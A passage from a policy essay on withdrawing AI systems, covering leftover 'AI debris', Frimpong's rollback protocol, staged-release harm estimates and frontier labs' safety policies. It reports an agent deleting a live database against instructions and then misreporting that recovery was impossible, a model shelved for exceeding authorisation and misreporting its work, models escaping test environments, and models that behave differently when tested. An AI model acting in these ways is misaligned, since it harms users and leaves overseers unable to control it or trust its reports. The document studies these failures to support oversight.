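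For most retired models, an encrypted offline copy seems the best choice. Deletion is better if a court or regulator requires it, if the developer had no right to the training data, or if the provider cannot protect a dangerous model. Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company. A buyer or a bankruptcy court might treat the weights as an asset to sell.

### Scores, routines and products that outlive a withdrawal

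A model's outputs may remain in other people's files even after its owner deletes it. In an invented example, the city of Norvale used a program for three years to score housing-benefit claims for fraud from 0 to 100, and investigators looked at claims above 80. The city switched the program off in June, but it had already copied the scores into case files and sent a "high risk" label to the debt-collection office every night. The office still had those labels in September.

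The scores have also distorted the city's statistics. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, and 2% of the claims in each are fraudulent. The program rated the harbour district as riskier, so investigators checked 1,000 claims there and only 100 in the hill district. If the program was no better than chance at picking claims within a district, they would find about 20 frauds in the harbour district and two in the hill district. A new program trained on those results would predict that fraud is ten times as common in the harbour district. Dividing the frauds found by the claims checked gives 2% for both districts, but the city can do that only if it kept a record of which claims its investigators checked.

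To settle the conflict between deleting and keeping records, Norvale should remove the scores and labels from every file that staff use and tell the debt-collection office to do the same. It should keep the originals in a locked archive that only the people handling appeals and claims can open.

A police department that stops using a program has limited control over the company that makes it. After the Los Angeles police dropped the crime-forecasting program PredPol, its maker changed its name to Geolitica within about a month, and its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". Public records requests showed that the company had contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed. In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues report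 that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the forecasting software.

A customer usually has no right to stop such sales. Its contract can require the vendor to return or delete the customer's data and forbid the vendor to reuse models trained on that data. The customer can also publish its reasons for stopping use of the product, listing every name the product has had, so that purchasing officers in other cities can find them.

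### Frimpong's protocol

Frimpong distinguishes such leftovers, or "AI debris", from technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make a running system harder to maintain. Engineers can repair a system while it is running, but after a withdrawal the institution has to deal with what remains once the system is gone. An auditor at Norvale could ask Frimpong's question about each of the six kinds.

| Kind of debris | Question for the auditor | What Norvale might find |
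|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the institution, whether or not the system affected them? | Eligible residents avoid applying |
| Accountability | Can the institution name who is responsible for putting things right? | The benefits and IT departments each name the other |
| Capability | Could staff do the old task competently today? | New investigators have never chosen cases themselves |
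| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? | "High risk" labels remain in debt-collection files |
| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's outputs? | A form still requires a score before a supervisor can approve a claim |
| Equity | Are particular people still bearing harm from past decisions? | Families are still repaying debts they did not owe |

The questions help separate problems that need different repairs. Norvale would need to change the form that requires a score and also retrain its investigators to judge claims without one, because neither repair would fix the other problem. One observation can belong to several kinds of problem, so counting the problems in each row would not measure the total damage.

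Frimpong's protocol for dealing with the debris has 13 steps, numbered from 0 to 12.

| Step | What the organisation does | Evidence it should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defines what triggers withdrawal | Criteria and a signed decision |
| 1 | Freezes the record of decisions | Outputs, decision logs and copies of data |
| 2 | Documents what the system was for and how staff used it | Intended uses, user roles and places of use |
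| 3 | Reviews incidents and near misses | Incident list and summary of causes |
| 4 | Checks whether outputs have contaminated data | History of each dataset and a retention plan |
| 5 | Looks for routines that still depend on the system | Procedures from before and after |
| 6 | Tests whether staff can do the work | Skills assessment and interviews |
| 7 | Assesses lost trust and exclusion | Complaints and feedback |
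| 8 | Provides appeals and redress | Appeals channel, deadlines and outcomes |
| 9 | Assigns responsibility for remaining risk | A named officer |
| 10 | Makes the corrections | List of actions and their progress |
| 11 | Informs the public | Notices and briefings |
| 12 | Archives the lessons | Review and revised purchasing terms |

For step 1, Norvale would save three years of scores, along with what investigators did about each. For step 4, the city would search every connected database for the score and its label, and would find the debt-collection files that way. For step 5, someone would follow a few new claims from application to payment and note each point where a clerk expected a number or a form had a field for one.

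The city should appoint the officer from step 9 and pause debt collection on the first day, as in any look-back, instead of following the steps strictly in order. The protocol covers deletion only through the retention plan in step 4, so Norvale would need separate legal advice on any data it had no right to hold. Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, so its cost and effect are unknown.

Another reason Frimpong doubts that organisations will volunteer is that documenting their own failures puts them at a disadvantage to rivals that don't document theirs. The organisations most likely to volunteer have the least to hide and the least need for the protocol. People who report aviation incidents have protection from some kinds of liability, and Frimpong wants comparable protection for freezing the record, reviewing incidents and naming who is responsible.

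A buyer that writes the protocol into a contract can enforce it by withholding payment. Norvale could hold back the last tenth of the vendor's fee until the vendor hands over its logs, a list of versions and a signed statement of what it has deleted. The city could not enforce its own part of the record this way, so that part would need an outside auditor or a regulator with the power to demand it.

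## Planning the release of a more capable model so that it can be undone

Frimpong's protocol begins when an organisation withdraws a system. The developer of a more capable model can do much of the work before release, while it still holds every copy and no customer depends on the model. Several failures in past cases began in this period. For example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and Knight Capital had no instructions for disconnecting a faulty program.

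The table lists eight preparations. Past withdrawals give each of them some support, but no developer has published a test of the whole plan.

| Preparation | Evidence for it | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights on computers the developer controls | OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew hosted models within hours or about a day | How long to host a model before publishing its weights |
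| Keep the previous model ready, with hardware to run it | ChatGPT stayed available while OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o | How much hardware to reserve |
| Agree on triggers and on who can act | GPT-4o's testers had doubts but could not block the launch | Whether written triggers make companies stop sooner |
| Allow sudden restriction in contracts | Anthropic's customers had few clear remedies when it suspended Fable 5 | Which terms work best |
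| Limit uses that have no fallback | Officials had to train home-care assessors in a hurry after courts struck down algorithms | Where to set the limits |
| Rehearse the withdrawal | Knight Capital's improvised rollback made its losses worse | Whether drills predict performance in an emergency |
| Release in stages | Anthropic's routing fault did little damage while it affected 0.8% of requests | The true rates of harm and reporting |
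| Log, back up and approve what agents do | Replit's users could restore a database that an AI agent had deleted | How many approvals a person can review carefully |

### Keeping the weights and a model to return to

A developer can roll back only the copies it controls. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because they had missed a required toxicity test. People had already downloaded the files and posted copies elsewhere.

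A developer that intends to publish weights can host the model first and publish later, when it knows more about the model's faults. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November. This showed that weights can be released gradually, but GPT-2 was far too weak to show how long a developer should wait before publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

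O'Brien and colleagues also warn developers about partners that hold copies of the weights. A developer should list all of these partners and check that each can switch the model off at any time, including at night and at weekends.

Rollback also requires a previous model that can take over. This is easy during a small first stage, because the old model is still serving nearly everyone. It becomes harder after full release, when the developer wants to use the old model's chips for something else.

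Suppose a new model handles 10 million conversations a day, and the old model would need 4,000 chips to handle the same number. The developer keeps 400 chips running the old model. If it withdraws the new model, it loads the old weights onto 600 of the new model's chips each hour. The old model can then take a tenth of the traffic immediately and all of it after six hours. If traffic is even through the day, the service will turn away about 1.1 million conversations during those six hours. The developer should therefore decide beforehand which customers get the first tenth, starting with emergency services and hospitals.

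These figures are invented, but there is a real shortage of chips. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because GPT-6 Astra was using so much capacity. A company that is short of chips has a strong reason not to keep idle ones in reserve for an older model.

The old model should stay ready to use for months, because the new one can become more dangerous after release without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that outside developers find ways to connect a model to new tools or make it work for longer on its own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise treats a single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what people may eventually get a model to do.

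### Agreeing on triggers and authority

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares the policies that 12 AI companies had published by that December. Nine of them included conditions for halting a release. These mostly applied when the company's safeguards could not contain a model's dangerous ability, such as helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time also covered models already in use. If the company could not reduce the risk by quicker means, such as blocking some answers, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one.

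At OpenAI the chief executive, or someone he designated, made the final decision on each release and could accept any remaining risk. At Anthropic the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve temporary safeguards. Like the senior nurse at St Anne's, a duty officer with no stake in the launch should be able to restrict a model without asking these executives.

A precise trigger can still be a poor one. xAI's policy required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, so a model that lied in 49% of cases could have met the requirement.

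OpenAI's framework is a better starting point because the company records, before approving a model, why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that reasoning. OpenAI could turn each condition into a trigger by specifying a threshold, a deadline for responding and who must act. For example, if two testers independently get the model to write working attack code, the duty officer would have one hour to restrict coding requests to approved customers.

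A developer needs much shorter deadlines for limiting the harm from an incident than for reporting it to the authorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several reporting deadlines. California requires developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law signed in December 2025 allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models allows two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

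### Writing contracts and limiting some uses

There is little public evidence about which contract terms make sudden restrictions workable, so the details here are a proposal.

The contract should list the grounds for an immediate restriction, name the fallback model, and set a deadline for the developer to notify customers. It should also specify who can challenge a restriction and how quickly the developer must answer, so that the developer cannot use safety as an excuse to break an inconvenient deal.

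A developer that owes customers full damages whenever it stops a model has a reason to leave a dangerous one running, but if it owes nothing, customers bear the whole cost of its mistakes. One compromise is to pay customers a modest fixed credit for any safety stop, and higher damages if the developer knew of the fault before release.

Some customers will have no safe fallback, and a contract is not enough for them. Suppose St Anne's nurses can spare a total of five hours a day to sort letters by hand, and each letter takes two minutes. They can sort 150 of the 400 letters that arrive each day, so a five-day suspension would leave 1,250 unread, some of them about possible cancers. The hospital could train more staff or keep a second program from another supplier. If it can do neither, it should not let the new model take over all the sorting.

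The developer can help by refusing to sell a new model for critical work until the customer has shown that it can operate for a day without the model. This would slow sales and exclude some small hospitals that could benefit from the model. A temporary limit on the share of letters the model sorts would be less severe than refusing the sale.

### Whether any laboratory has rehearsed a withdrawal

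The clearest public evidence comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, asked companies about their emergency plans around the end of 2025. Z.ai answered that in the previous 12 months it had successfully tested a full rollback, which included models its own staff were using, and had held at least one live emergency drill. It said it could return to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It also reported a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster.

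Z.ai reported this about itself in a survey, and the published answer does not describe what went wrong in the drill or how long the rollback actually took. Z.ai also publishes the weights of many of its models, and it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

OpenAI told the institute that it could quickly roll back models worldwide and cited the GPT-4o rollback as evidence. It also has formal response plans and staff on call. A real rollback is stronger evidence than a drill, but this one covers only one kind of failure. OpenAI had a recent version to return to, and the fault did not involve an attacker or an agent that was still acting.

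OpenAI can stop models much faster during research than after deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a mechanism that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. A research model is simpler to stop because it has no customers who must be moved to another model.

A useful rehearsal would test the parts that failed in earlier cases. On an ordinary weekday, the duty officer would order a rollback without warning the engineers. They would move 1% of users to the previous model, then a whole region, and time each step. A second team would check every server for requests still reaching the new model, a kind of check that nobody made at Knight Capital. Staff would also phone a few critical customers to see whether they could switch to their fallback. The developer should publish the times and what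 failed so that customers can tell whether the plan has been tested.

### How much harm staged release prevents

Suppose a developer releases a new model in stages on a service that handles 10 million conversations a day. The new model has a fault that harms one person in every 10,000 conversations, and one in 100 of those people reports it immediately. The developer takes three days from the first report to confirm the fault and withdraw the model.

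The expected number of people harmed is

1/*r* + *s* × *N* × *h* × *D*

where *r* is the share of harms that people report, *s* the share of conversations using the new model, *N* the number of conversations a day, *h* the share of them that cause harm, and *D* the delay in days after the first report.

| Share using the new model | People harmed each day | Expected time to first report | Harmed before first report | Harmed in the next three days |
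|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 days | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 day | 100 | 300 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2.4 hours | 100 | 3,000 |

Only one harm in 100 leads to a report, so about 100 people are harmed before the first report, however many users the release stage includes. A smaller stage spreads those 100 harms over a longer time. After the report, fewer people are harmed while the developer investigates: 10 a day instead of 1,000.

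To reduce the first 100 people harmed, the developer itself has to detect more of the harm. If its monitoring software recognised one harmful conversation in five, the first alert would come after about five people had been harmed. The total number harmed at the 1% stage would then fall from 130 to 35.

Rare faults also take longer to appear in the small stage. Ten days at 1% without a report are weak evidence of safety, since a model with this fault would have a 37% chance of producing no reports in that time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 30 days.

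A developer can compromise by holding each stage for three days and then increasing access tenfold. A fault that harms someone in one of every 1,000 conversations has a 95% chance of producing a report during the 1% stage. A fault ten times rarer has the same chance during the 10% stage, and a fault a hundred times rarer has it at full release. In each case, the fault is harming about 100 people a day when the report arrives. The developer therefore tends to learn of common faults, which would do the most damage at full release, while few people are using the model.

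Real reports are harder to interpret. Suppose that at the 10% stage the developer also gets two unfounded complaints a day, as it did with the old model. A fault would raise the average from two complaints a day to three. If the developer only counted complaints and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about two weeks for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. By then the model would have harmed about 1,400 people. Reading each complaint and trying to reproduce the fault would usually be much faster.

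The calculation is also valid only if harm appears immediately and the first users resemble the rest. An AI companion that gradually makes a user more isolated may prompt no complaints for months. To detect slow harms, the developer should choose the first users at random and compare them with people still using the old model. Volunteers and employees would be a poor sample because they are likely to be more experienced and less vulnerable than other users.

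The calculation does not apply to attackers. If a model can help someone build a weapon, one user with a stolen account may be enough to cause serious harm, and a release to 1% of users might include that person. The developer of such a model should choose the first users by who they are and what they intend to do with it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

### What a rollback cannot reverse

A rollback changes which model answers future requests. It does not affect copies of the weights that other people hold or undo anything the withdrawn model has already done.

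The second problem grows when models work as agents, which carry out tasks with a user's files, accounts and software. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. By Lemkin's account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, including records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it himself.

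The records were recovered from the backup, and returning to an earlier version of the agent would not have restored any of them. Lemkin's instruction to stop making changes could not block the deletion, because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

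The incident supports three precautions for agents. Logs should come from the database and other software that the agent acts on, since the agent's own account may be false, as Lemkin found. Backups should be kept where the agent cannot access them, and someone should test them regularly. The agent should need a person's approval before taking any irreversible action.

The approval screen should show what will happen in concrete terms, such as "delete 1,206 records from the live database; last backup nine days ago". If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, its user will probably stop reading the requests. Developers can reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. A deleted file can stay in a hidden folder for a week, and a payment can be held for an hour before it leaves the account. The user then has to approve only the few actions that cannot be delayed or undone.

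Restoring a backup cannot undo some actions. The recipient of a confidential email has already read it, and an attacker who has used a model to break into a network may still have access after the model is withdrawn. The developer needs logs that show which users and outside systems were affected, so that it can warn those users and the people who run those systems. Someone then has to repair the damage in each place.

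A model's outputs can also outlast it as training data for other models. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained their Alpaca model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Stanford soon took down the public demonstration, and OpenAI retired the model that generated the examples in January 2024, but the examples are still available for download.

Filtering the training data that a faulty model generated may not remove everything the model has passed on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. Another model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the sequences contained no reference to them. The effect appeared when the two models had started from the same or closely matched weights, as successive models from one company might. A developer should therefore label all training data with the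 exact model that produced it. If it later withdraws that model, it can at least identify the successors it may need to test or retrain.

| What remains after a rollback | What the developer can prepare |
|---|---|
| Published weights | A period of hosting before publication |
| Deleted or altered data | Backups outside the agent's reach |
| Messages, payments and orders | A delay or human approval before each takes effect |
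| Break-ins at other organisations | Independent logs and a list of whom to warn |
| Outputs in other models' training data | Labels showing which model produced each example |

### Use inside the laboratory

A model can do irreversible things before its release, because developers use their newest models for their own research and programming. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped internal test environments, and that some broke into real systems while pursuing their assigned goals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training after one such escape by an unreleased model.

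OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, has separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should also have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it.

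On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment. The wait does not stop staff from using the model for other work, but Anthropic had separately delayed full internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

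The two-week wait gives staff time to look for faults before the new model writes training data or software for its successor. After that, the successor could inherit the faults, and withdrawing the model would not remove its influence. If staff run 20,000 tasks a day, or 280,000 in all, a model that does something dangerous in one task out of 100,000 would probably do so two or three times during the wait. If monitoring catches one such case in five, staff would have about a 43% chance of noticing the fault in that time.

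That chance would be lower for a model that behaves well when it recognises a test, a possibility O'Brien and colleagues raise. The length of the wait should therefore depend on what staff find. A fixed 14 days could become a formality if nobody has the power to extend it.

Critics have mostly discussed how much the wait would slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If adopted throughout a period of very rapid progress, a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland considers this worthwhile, partly as practice for longer waits. Amodei has proposed that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two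 months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He calculates that it would gain the world only 84 days over six generations of models, and argues that a company that fears catastrophe should stop even if its rivals do not. He counts only the total delay, but a short wait could still prevent a serious accident if staff find a fault in those two weeks and the company acts on it.

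### GPT-6.1 Astra, a stop before release

After the GPT-4o rollback, it was unclear whether OpenAI would hold back a model because of its behavior in tests if users would probably like it. It did so in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed it would not release, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other tested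 whether it accurately reported what it had done, both of which Replit's agent had failed to do.

The decision meant that OpenAI gave up a product launch, but no customer had to switch models or lose one they relied on. GPT-6 Astra, only weeks old, remained available. Stopping before release also prevented any harm that a staged release would have revealed only after it happened to someone.

The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would decide next time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI had not publicly explained what the two evaluations covered. Barez also warned that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI should therefore test any repaired version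 on tasks not used in the repair.

### Objections to relying on rollback

A developer that can easily withdraw a model may test it less carefully before release. Zhang and colleagues compare preventing AI emergencies to fire-resistant building codes and responding to them to fire escapes; a rollback plan is the second kind of measure. No study has measured whether having such a plan makes AI companies test less carefully, but the earlier example shows how large that effect would have to be to cancel the benefit. A faulty model at full release harms 3,100 people with a three-day delay, and 1,100 if rehearsals cut the delay to one day. If the chance of releasing such a fault was 10%, the faster rollback would still reduce expected harm unless hurried testing raised that chance above 28%.

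Rollback brings no such benefit for irreversible harms, and even a little extra haste makes things worse. The developer should therefore assess those risks as if it had no rollback plan. A promise to withdraw the model later should never count as a reason to publish weights or let agents act without backups.

Dependence is a more serious difficulty, because a developer may have a working rollback but no longer dare to use it. OpenAI gave in to protests over the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, but not in February 2026. Returning users to a similar model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, is much easier than taking away a model they depend on. A rollback plan is therefore most reliable in the first weeks after release, and the developer should check every few months whether critical customers can still switch.

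A company that withdraws a model may also lose customers to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues worry that cautious companies will fall behind careless ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety policy saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). If several companies reserve that right, one careless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

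There is some evidence that caution costs less than companies fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay in November 2026. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to the withdrawal of a model that was already earning money. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement might be hard to reach. Companies might more easily agree to tell each other about serious faults at once and to test their own models for them. Customers who left one company because of a fault would then be less likely to find the same fault in another company's model.

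Finally, the older model may be less safe than the one it replaces. GPT-5, for example, was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, although GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Before release, the developer should run the older model through the new model's safety tests, so that in an emergency it only has to check the older model for the newly discovered fault. If neither model is safe for a particular use, the developer should suspend that use and use the safer model for everything else.
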